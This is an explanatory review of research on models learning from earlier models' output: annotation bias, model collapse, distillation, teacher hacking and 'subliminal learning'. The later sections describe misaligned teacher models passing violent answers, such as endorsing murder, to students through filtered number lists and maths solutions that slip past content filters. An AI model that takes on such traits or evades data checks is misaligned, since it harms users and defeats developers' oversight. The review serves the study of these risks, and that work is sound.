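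Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with versions of ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of the ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. They could test three dates on which the service switched to a newer GPT version, and the trend in diversity turned downwards at each one. Over the whole period, however, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

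When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They don't know why the drops occurred, and they can't tell from the data whether the new versions had learned from opinions that the old ones had influenced.

### What a successor would learn

None of these studies trained a later model on labels that an earlier model's suggestions had influenced. Schroeder and colleagues and Choi and colleagues studied only the labels, and the warnings about crowd workers' text are inferences from other research on synthetic data. Glickman and Sharot came closest, but their classifier learned from answers people gave unaided, and they did not train a second one on the answers of the people it had influenced.

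In principle, whether the error survives depends on how often people accept it. Suppose five annotators check the output of a model that labels every sarcastic review as praise. If each of them accepts the mistake 30% of the time, the majority's label is wrong for 16% of the sarcastic reviews, and a successor that recognises sarcasm and learns the most common label for it will correct the error. If each accepts it 70% of the time, the majority's label is wrong for 84% of them, so the successor will repeat the error and the next annotators will see the same wrong suggestion.

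### When assistance is worth the risk

Suggestions can improve labels as well as distort them. In the Prolific study, Veselovsky and colleagues found that the summaries they classed as model-written kept 40% of the essential keywords from the original abstracts, compared with 31% for human ones. Directly asking workers not to use a model made the human summaries slightly worse on this measure. A developer who wants good summaries may welcome the model's help, but it defeats the purpose of a study of how people summarise.

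Accurate suggestions can also improve people's own judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in the estimates they gave before seeing its answer fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

Model suggestions help annotators most when the task is hard for people and the model is better at it. Suppose unaided annotators are wrong 40% of the time, so a majority vote of five is wrong on about 32% of items. If they saw suggestions from a model with 20% error, and each accepted 90% of its correct suggestions and 80% of its wrong ones, the majority's error could fall to about 20%. But nearly all the remaining errors would come from the model, so a successor trained on these labels would learn most of its predecessor's mistakes.

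Noise in the human answers caused the face classifier to exaggerate a small bias, so suggestions that make the labels more consistent could also limit that exaggeration. The suggestions would have to be mostly right, because annotators who consistently accept a wrong suggestion also produce consistent labels.

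## Generative models trained on their predecessors' output

Annotators can reject a model's suggestions, but when a model writes whole training examples, its successor may learn from them before anyone checks them. Repeated training on such *synthetic data* can lead to *model collapse*, in which models' output first loses rare content and then gets worse in quality. Researchers have proved that collapse happens in some simple training loops, but they disagree about how far those results apply to models that also train on human data.

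In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) attribute collapse to three kinds of error. The main one comes from training each generation on a finite sample, because chance determines which examples the sample includes. This error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

Another kind of error comes from a limited model family. A model that can represent only one peak won't fit two-peaked data well, even with unlimited data. On its own, this error arises only in the first generation, because a successor can match a single-peaked predecessor exactly. The remaining kind of error comes from imperfect training, such as an optimisation method that favours certain solutions, and it can recur in every generation even with unlimited data.

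These errors can reinforce each other. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the change in a model's parameters from one generation to the next as a random walk. If the training method is also biased, the sample size has to grow faster to prevent collapse.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Suppose the model is a normal distribution, which has only a mean and a variance. Each generation draws *n* numbers from its predecessor and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted variance is their average squared distance from their own mean. Because the numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, this estimate is too small on average:

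expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance.

With *n* = 100 numbers per generation, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% each generation. After 100 generations, an average of about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains. A few runs with unusually large variances pull that average up, and in a typical run only about 13% remains. With a million numbers per generation, the expected loss after 100 generations is only 0.01%.

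Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. The expected variance then stays constant, but each run still collapses. As a simple example, suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but two generations, one with each factor, leave only 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the variance. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance tends to zero even with the correction, and that the number of generations this takes grows roughly in proportion to *n*.

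### Why rare content goes first

The simplest language model records how often each word occurs in a text and then generates words at those frequencies. If a word appears once in a text of 10,000 words, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in the next 10,000 words the model generates. If it doesn't appear, the next model trained on that output gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. For a word that appears ten times, the chance of being lost this way is about 1 in 22,000.

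Suresh and colleagues give a formula for how long words last. If a rare word appears λ times in the original text, its chance of surviving *k* generations is about

1 − exp(−λ*g*ₖ),

where *g*ₖ is a number between 1/*k* and 3/*k*. Working it out for a long text gives these results.

| Appearances in the original text | Chance of surviving 10 generations | Chance of surviving 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
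| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

If the chain runs for long enough, only one word remains, and each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original text. The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a set of synthetic records, and each model copies the proportions in its predecessor's sample. The group eventually disappears in 95% of chains and makes up the whole dataset in the other 5%. Its average share across many chains stays at 5%, so an analyst who looked only at the average would miss the losses.

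Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied these effects over many generations of models. They found that training on predecessors' output can reduce performance, fairness and the representation of minority groups, even when the original dataset is unbiased. They also simulated a remedy called algorithmic reparation, in which developers choose training batches that represent the groups better. This made the models fairer, but it requires developers to know which group each record belongs to.

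### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested their theory on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from the same articles. They then trained each new model on the continuations generated by the one before it.

They measured perplexity on real text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens (words or parts of words). Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations received no original data, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means a rise from 20 to 28, although those figures are hard to reconcile with the first model's 34. When they kept a random 10% of the original data, performance worsened only slightly.

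Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more passages to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Penalising repetition doubled perplexity and didn't fix the problem.

The later models still predicted Wikipedia text far better than the model had before any fine-tuning. The researchers generated text with beam search, which may also have contributed to the damage. Beam search made text more repetitive in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment too.

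### Replacement and accumulation

In most of that experiment, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this *replacement* with *accumulation*, in which developers keep all the earlier data and add the new synthetic data to it.

"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Prediction error on held-out stories rose with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, but it stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Adding stories also makes the training set larger, so another experiment replaced the old data with ever larger synthetic datasets. The models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the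 experiments measured drift from one particular dataset, not from human writing.

Accumulation worked less well for variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, trained on photographs of celebrities. Their error kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

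### The regression result step by step

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a linear regression. Real outcomes follow *y* = *x*·*w*\* + noise, where *w*\* holds the true weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model fits *T* examples with *d* features. Because of the noise, it learns the weights *w*₁ = *w*\* + *e*₁. Its expected squared error, which we can call *V*, is

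*V* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

The first model then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size. Under replacement, the second model sees only these labels and learns

*w*₂ = *w*₁ + *e*₂ = *w*\* + *e*₁ + *e*₂.

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. After *n* generations the expected squared error is *nV*.

Under accumulation, generation *n* trains on *n* batches of equal size. The first *n* − 1 batches alone would give the previous weights, *w*ₙ₋₁, and the newest batch alone would give *w*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ. Fitting all the batches together gives the weighted average:

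*w*ₙ = [(*n* − 1)*w*ₙ₋₁ + (*w*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ)] / *n* = *w*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ/*n*.

Each new error is therefore divided by *n*, and its square by *n*². The total expected squared error is

*V*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *V*π²/6, or about 1.64*V*. The next table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, generation *n* trains on *n* times as much data as the first model, all of it from its immediate predecessor.

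| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Accumulation limits the new errors, but every later model still has the old error, *e*₁, in full because no more real data enters the loop to correct it.

### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Strong Model Collapse* that larger datasets can eventually stop improving a model if even 1% of the training data is synthetic.

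Their result also comes from a linear regression. Suppose a share *p* of the labels comes from a model with the wrong weights, and the predictions of that model differ from the truth by an average squared distance of *c*². With plenty of data, the successor's weights end up a fraction *p* of the way from the true weights to the wrong ones, which gives a squared error of *p*²*c*². Adding the usual error from a sample of *n* examples gives roughly

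error = σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*².

More data reduces the first term but not the second. If σ² and *c*² are both 1 and there are 100 features, a 1% synthetic share makes the second term 0.0001, and it takes a million examples to make the first term that small. At a 10% share, the second term is 0.01, and the first term falls to that size with 10,000 examples. Collapse is therefore "strong" in the sense that more data of the same mixture can't remove the damage, even if the damage is tiny.

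The researchers also trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. Even a moderate share of synthetic stories slowed the improvement from more data. The researchers expected performance to plateau eventually, but they saw only the slowdown in this test. They did observe a plateau in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

The two regression results are compatible because they assume different kinds of error. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic labels are wrong by a fixed amount, however much data there is. In the accumulation result, the first model's error comes only from its limited sample, so this error shrinks if every generation uses more data. Developers therefore have more reason to worry if their generator makes systematic mistakes than if its mistakes are only random.

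### What counts as collapse

Researchers also use "collapse" to mean different things. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any increase in average error as collapse, while others require a catastrophic increase or one that continues without limit. Other definitions are based on shrinking variance, lost rare content, merged categories, invented content or a weaker benefit from additional data. Two of the position paper's four authors had also worked on the accumulation study.

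Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on accumulating data, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued from the same graph that accumulation had avoided collapse rather than merely delayed it, because the error had stopped increasing.

The bell curve shows how easy it is to confuse the definitions. With the corrected variance estimate, its expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean, not the lost tails. The mean takes a small random step in every generation, and nothing pulls it back.

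Accumulation can also fail outright. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study models that fit all past data by maximum likelihood. If the model family is smooth enough and the data identify its parameters well, every generation stays close to the true distribution, even as the real share of the data approaches zero. The number of samples per generation needs to grow only slowly with the number of generations. They also construct cases that violate these conditions, in which the first model is excellent but the second may already be badly wrong, although half its data is real. They believe neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately.

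The table sets out the main assumptions behind the conflicting conclusions.

| Analysis | What happens to earlier data | Error in the synthetic data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, bell curve | Discarded | Random sampling error | Variance tends to zero |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, regression | Kept | Random error, smaller with larger batches | Error stays below 1.64 times the first model's |
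| Dohmatob and colleagues, regression | One mixture of real and synthetic data | Fixed error that more data cannot reduce | Improvement stops at a level set by the synthetic share |
| Barzilai and Shamir, well-behaved models | Kept | Random sampling error | Every generation stays close to the truth |
| Barzilai and Shamir, constructed exceptions | Kept | Small at first, then suddenly large | Collapse can occur in the second generation |

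New human data can prevent collapse. In Hardt's analysis, a fixed share of human data in every round is enough to bring a model back to human text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a minimum weight for newly collected real data, above which collapse does not occur. The real data can also reach a model indirectly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that, in a network of models that train on each other's output, a model can learn from synthetic data alone without collapsing if the models supplying it have stable sources themselves.

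A dataset can lose its old human text even as it grows. In *FORTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) added a new batch of human text at each of six stages, but the latest model also rewrote all the earlier batches, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. The researchers couldn't reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages. They delayed collapse by ignoring, during training, any token that the model already predicted with high confidence, since models tend to be most confident about their own text. By their measure, models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data.

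### From new images to copies

Some damage appears long before the variance gets close to zero. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on small pictures of animals and vehicles. Each later generation trained only on images from the one before it. The first models produced new pictures, but after several generations the models could only copy their training data.

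The researchers measured the average distance between each generated image and the most similar training image. This distance fell almost exponentially from one generation to the next, but more slowly when the initial dataset was larger. Models that started with only 1,024 images copied training images from the beginning.

Their explanation is that the images gather into many tight clusters. The clusters stay spread over roughly the same range, so the overall variance is a poor measure of this clustering. But each dataset contains less information than the last, which makes it easier to memorise. The researchers estimated this information as the entropy of the training data, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance measure.

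The image models lost their ability to create anything new within a few generations, which weakens the reassuring argument that such losses would take a very long time. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that, in a simple word-frequency model, the time until only one word remains is proportional to the size of the dataset. With the amount of text now available, that could take trillions of generations. However, the image models trained on far less data and had no original images to fall back on.

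### Replayed random numbers

Part of the rapid collapse in language-model experiments may come from a software setting. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that a common way of generating text can make thousands of supposedly independent samples share the same random numbers.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. To choose one, vLLM, a program that runs such models, draws a random number for each token, divides the token's probability by that number and picks the token with the highest result. This method samples correctly for any single request. But if a developer sets one random seed for a whole batch, every request gets the same random numbers at the same step. Tokens with small random numbers then appear in the same position in many unrelated texts.

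Training on those texts makes the lucky tokens more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, it favors the same tokens again, and they are chosen even more often. Liu and Han tested each part of this loop by changing only the seeds. They measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. The table gives the results for StableLM-2-1.6B, which has 1.6 billion parameters.

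| How the seeds were set | Diversity at the start | Diversity after three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed for all requests and all generations | 0.981 | 0.152 |
| Same seed for all requests, new seed each generation | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| Different seed for each request, repeated each generation | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Different seed for each request and each generation | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Seven models from five families quickly lost diversity when the seed was both shared and repeated, and separate seeds prevented this in all seven. Training also encoded the repeated phrases in the StableLM model's weights. When the researchers gave this damaged model a separate seed for each request, its diversity recovered to 0.82, but one phrase still opened 46% of its texts.

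Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models tested drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three generations. Those three kept high diversity scores because their nonsensical texts differed from one another. Most of the experiments consist of a single chain of models. The rapid loss did not occur when the researchers made the sampling less random.

It is unknown how many earlier results the problem affects. Liu and Han found that three quarters of the texts in one released dataset from a published study of model collapse appeared 54 to 60 times each, close to what a shared seed would produce. They don't claim that this changes the study's conclusions. A shared seed can't explain the jackrabbits, because beam search doesn't use random numbers.

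### Models in current use

Developers of production models don't normally train each model only on the last one's output. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these developers use more data over time, filter it better and keep their older human text. They therefore predict that average performance will not collapse, but they expect models to lose some rare content, and they don't know how much or how quickly.

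The nearest direct evidence comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which tested a single round of training on mixtures of natural and synthetic text. Adding web text rephrased by a model could speed up training considerably. Adding textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often made performance worse, especially with small amounts of data. Rephrased text keeps much of its human source's content, which may explain the difference.

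These results contradict the claim that any synthetic data harms a model, but one round of training can't show whether small losses build up. The experiments that repeat the training don't settle the question for production models either, because they use small models and much simpler data. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would retrain a large model over several generations, with and without synthetic data, and measure how much each version retains about rare subjects.

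Companies also can't control the whole loop, because text from one company's model can enter another's training data through the web. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that researchers have seldom examined the long-term effects of this exchange. A company can archive the human text it already has, but it needs newer text to cover new events, words and subjects, and a larger share of that text may be synthetic.

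## What a student model inherits from its teacher

Developers often use *distillation*, training a *student* model to imitate a *teacher* model, usually because the teacher is good but expensive to run. Because the student is trained to copy, it can acquire the teacher's mistakes along with its abilities. It can also acquire traits that nobody can find in the training data.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the method's use in several leading Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4, for instance, learned from more than ten specialist teachers. Much of the appeal is that distillation can take less compute than reinforcement learning. For one Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning, and gave a better score on a mathematics test. The 1,800 GPU-hours don't include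 the compute used to build the teacher.

### Probabilities or text

Developers who can see the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token can train the student to match all of them. If *q*(*a*) is the teacher's probability for token *a* and *p*(*a*) is the student's, the loss at each point in the text is

−Σ *q*(*a*) log *p*(*a*), summed over all tokens *a*.

It is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Developers who have only the teacher's text use the loss

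−log *p*(*y*),

where *y* is the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher samples tokens according to its own probabilities, the two losses are equal on average, although each sampled token carries much less information. If the teacher always writes its most likely token, they differ.

Suppose a teacher is wrong about the capital of Australia, while the student starts out mostly right.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Other |
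|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Teacher | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Student that matches the teacher's probabilities | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Student that matches the teacher's most likely answer | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Measured against the teacher's probabilities, the original student, which answers correctly, has a loss of 1.84, while a student that copies the teacher's error has a loss of 0.85. Training lowers this loss, so it replaces the correct answer with the wrong one. If the student is trained only on the teacher's most likely answer, it learns to give the wrong answer with certainty, even though the teacher was unsure.

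In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. This gives the student guidance on its own mistakes, which might never appear in text the teacher writes. But the guidance can be wrong. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared the probabilities that teachers gave to correct and incorrect solutions of the same problem. On some tasks, the teacher gave the incorrect solution a higher probability more than half the time, and doubling the teacher's size lowered that share by only a few percentage points.

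### When closer imitation makes a student worse

The distillation loss can't reveal a teacher's errors, because it measures only the distance between student and teacher. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows this for models that predict a number. Let *t*₀ be the true value, *t* the teacher's output and *s* the student's, and measure each error as half the average squared difference. Then

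student's true error = imitation error + teacher's error + average of (*t*₀ − *t*)(*t* − *s*).

When the student copies the teacher perfectly, *s* = *t*, and only the teacher's error remains. Suppose the true value is 10 and the teacher's output is 8. A student that outputs 9 has an imitation error of 0.5 and a true error of 0.5. More training moves its output to 8, which lowers its imitation error to 0 but raises its true error to 2.

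Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, looked for this pattern in language models. They call it *teacher hacking* when a student keeps getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the truth. Normally nobody can measure the distance to the truth, so they made a 3-billion-parameter model the "oracle" and treated its answers as correct by definition. They trained an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student on the oracle's summaries of 25,000 news articles. The student then learned from the teacher's probabilities on summaries of 200,000 articles, repeating the same set 50 times.

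The student's distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose by roughly 5% or less, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. This differs from ordinary overfitting because the student was still getting closer to the teacher on articles it had not trained on.

Teacher hacking did not appear when the teacher or the student wrote new summaries throughout training, or when training stopped after one to three passes through the data. Hacking got worse when the data had fewer articles and more summaries of each, with the total number of summaries held constant. Developers without an oracle may still be able to detect hacking, because the student's distance from the teacher stopped following its usual smooth curve when hacking began.

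### Social bias and writing habits

A teacher model can be biased without ever writing a false sentence. Suppose it recommends a salary of $90,000 for a man and $86,000 for a woman with the same qualifications. A reviewer who sees only one of these figures could find it reasonable, but a student trained on thousands of such recommendations can learn the gap.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, had Llama 3.1 write biographies of people in six professions and mixed them with real ones. They then trained the same model on the mixture, so it was its own teacher. Synthetic biographies made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of 3,600 biographies. Some prompts asked for biased text, while a neutral version had no gender cues.

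With any type of synthetic data, the model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, but the increase was generally larger for men. Someone counting the biographies would not have predicted this, because under the neutral prompt Llama wrote more about women than men in every profession except architecture.

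GPT-4o-mini moved in the opposite direction. When the researchers replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with synthetic ones, its recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men. They suggest its earlier fairness training may be the cause. They also tried to reduce bias by adding a warning about it to the synthetic text, masking words that identify a group, and penalising differences between real and synthetic text. Each method helped with some tasks and biases but not others.

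Removing a bias from the teacher does not guarantee an unbiased student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that distillation can make a student rely more on misleading shortcuts in the data, and that a larger teacher doesn't prevent this. The benefits of debiasing transferred well when teacher and student were similar in size. One of the paper's remedies is to start the student from the teacher's weights.

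Students also pick up habits that nobody deliberately trained into them. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's writing. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues, but students reproduced grammatical patterns that their teachers used often, such as a particular sequence of adjectives, nouns and verbs.

### A preference passed on through numbers

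In all these cases, the training text has some visible connection to what the student learns. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that a trait could still pass from teacher to student without that connection, an effect the paper calls *subliminal learning*. The main experiment had five steps.

1. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt (a standing instruction) that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
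2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers 30,000 times.
3. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, which eliminated 23–38% of answers across the teachers tested. The researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the owl prompt, trained on these lists for ten passes.
5. The researchers asked this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

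The student answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Results were similar for the other four animals and five trees in the experiment. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without a special prompt showed no comparable shift. Numbers from teachers with a different favourite animal didn't make students answer "owl" more often either, so the effect depended on the particular teacher.

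The researchers then tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes it give harmful answers, such as endorsing violence, to unrelated questions. They used this misaligned model as the teacher. The table shows how often its students gave misaligned answers to neutral questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

| Training data | What the filter removed | Student of misaligned teacher | Students of control teachers |
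|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Wrong formats and 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 | About 10% | Under 1% |
| Worked solutions to school mathematics problems | Wrong answers and any sign of misalignment | About 8% | Under 1% |

A strict filter removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's mathematics solutions. Some of the student's answers still recommended murder or eliminating humanity, which was far more extreme than anything in the solutions that remained.

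Hidden references to owls or violence in the number lists probably don't explain what the student model inherits. Showing the lists to a model as examples in its prompt, without training on them, did not change its favourite animal. Training on the lists also had little effect on most models of a different type from the teacher. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, but they reportedly started from the same weights.

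### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights. The teacher takes one small training step on any task, which changes its weights by εΔ, where ε is the step's size and Δ is its direction. The student then takes one step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs, even ones unrelated to the task.

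For a model with a single output and a squared-error loss, the argument is short. On an input *x*, the teacher's output changes by about ε*c*(*x*), where *c*(*x*) measures how strongly a move in direction Δ affects that output. The student's gradient step tries to reproduce this change. Its overlap with the teacher's step, the dot product of the two directions, is

2ε × average of *c*(*x*)².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. If the overlap is above zero and the steps are small enough, the student also improves at the teacher's task.

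In a simple example, the teacher and student each have two weights that start at 0, and each model outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Training the teacher to give a higher output on the input (1, 1) moves its weights to (0.1, 0.1), which raises that output from 0 to 0.2. The student trains only on the input (1, 0), where it learns to match the teacher's output of 0.1 by moving its weights to (0.1, 0). This also raises the student's output on (1, 1) from 0 to 0.1, half of the teacher's increase, even though the student never saw that input.

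If the two models start with different weights, the student's first step mostly closes the gap between their starting points, and the teacher's small change hardly affects that step. The theorem covers one small step with full outputs and no filtering, while the experiments used many steps on filtered samples. The theorem also guarantees only the direction of the student's movement, so the effect could be too small to notice.

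An experiment with small image classifiers shows that a student can inherit much of its teacher's ability. Cloud and colleagues gave each network ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and 50 extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started with the same weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it became good at recognising digits. A student with different starting weights could also learn to recognise digits this way, though less well, if it had first learned to imitate the untrained teacher.

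### A direction in the activations

The theorem doesn't explain how training on numbers makes a language model favour owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to a single *steering vector*. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a direction in these activations, and adding it pushes the model towards some behaviour, such as mentioning cats.

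The researchers calculated one such vector for the teacher by averaging the difference between a model's activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral prompt. For the student, they averaged the change in activations that training produced, using a neutral prompt both before and after training. As training went on, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's. A student trained on ordinary numbers showed almost no alignment.

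Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect, even though the cat prompt was still there. Adding the vector to a model with no cat prompt produced numbers that transmitted the preference. In the trained student, undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the trait.

A steering vector that makes a model mention cats also slightly shifts which numbers the model writes, and that shift is specific to the model. A student of the same type can match the numbers by learning the vector, and it then mentions cats too. This is why meaningless data can transmit a trait. In a different model, the vector for "cat" affects numbers differently, so matching the numbers doesn't make that model mention cats.

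This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students of Qwen2.5-7B generally learned to prefer the ones that a steering vector could get Qwen2.5-7B to name. Neither steering nor training on the numbers had any effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

### How often the effect appears

Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them, whose capacity depends on a setting called the rank. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The effect also depended on the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes. The optimiser had to adjust the step size for each weight, because otherwise a few very large gradients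 outweighed the signal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. In one experiment, Qwen named the wolf as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, it did so in 1% of answers at LoRA rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The rank 32 figure fell to 13% when the researchers left out the standard system prompt that the student had seen in training. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, produced no effect.

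"Artifact" may be too strong a word, because the theorem doesn't depend on LoRA and neither did the results with image classifiers. Transfer can also fail because of how the student was trained. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it. They either added meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the table that converts tokens into numbers.

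In a September 2026 replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría also found large differences between models. They could not repeat the GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service. They used three models with downloadable weights and added preferences for actors and politicians. Qwen showed a strong effect, Gemma a weaker one and Ministral almost none. In the most extreme case, Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Trump, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers.

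Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers meant to promote them. The effect also appeared, though generally more weakly, when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Single-digit numbers carried more of the trait than three-digit ones, although the researchers had expected them to carry less.

Using a teacher of a different type is only a partial safeguard. According to Hu and colleagues, recent work by Draganov and others shows that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions rather than only continuing lists of numbers. Ordinary distillation data are usually broad. Developers also often give the teacher and student the same starting point without trying to, for example by training several versions of a model from one base or by having a model attempt tasks and then training it on its successful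 attempts.

Most of these demonstrations involve one teacher, one student and a strong trait that researchers gave the teacher on purpose. The models that companies distil are more likely to have weak and mixed tendencies, and a preference for owls is much simpler than a habit of hiding mistakes. The insecure-code teacher is closer to a realistic accident, because its violent answers were a side effect of training on insecure code. Researchers did not plant the grammatical habits that Wadhwa and colleagues found, but those habits were visible in the text. One round of distillation also can't show whether a trait would survive many generations.

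### Filtering the data and changing the training

Filters work on errors that a reader or program can recognise. If a teacher model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a fact-checker can delete the sentence. Subliminal learning shows that a student model can still learn a trait after every visible mention of it is removed from the training data, because the signal can be spread across thousands of harmless examples.

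Suppose a teacher's preference makes it write the digit 7 in 10.2% of places instead of 10%. No single list would look suspicious, but 10,000 lists of ten digits would contain about 10,200 sevens instead of 10,000, a difference roughly twice the typical chance variation. The real signal involves more than digit counts, since Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened it. In the replication, a simple classifier for distinguishing the numbers of a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

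A method that examines the whole dataset can still recover the teacher's trait. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to produce the data. Their method first finds a list of numbers to use in place of a written prompt. It then has the model put that list into words and keeps the wording that best predicts the data. In 18 of 20 attempts on Qwen's number lists, the recovered prompt named the right animal. The method also worked on data from which a student had learned nothing, but it was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt.

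Developers can also change how the student trains. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) proposes *liminal training*, which penalises the student for departing from its original probabilities. The penalty stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then declines steadily to zero. In the paper's main test, teachers with a favourite animal wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

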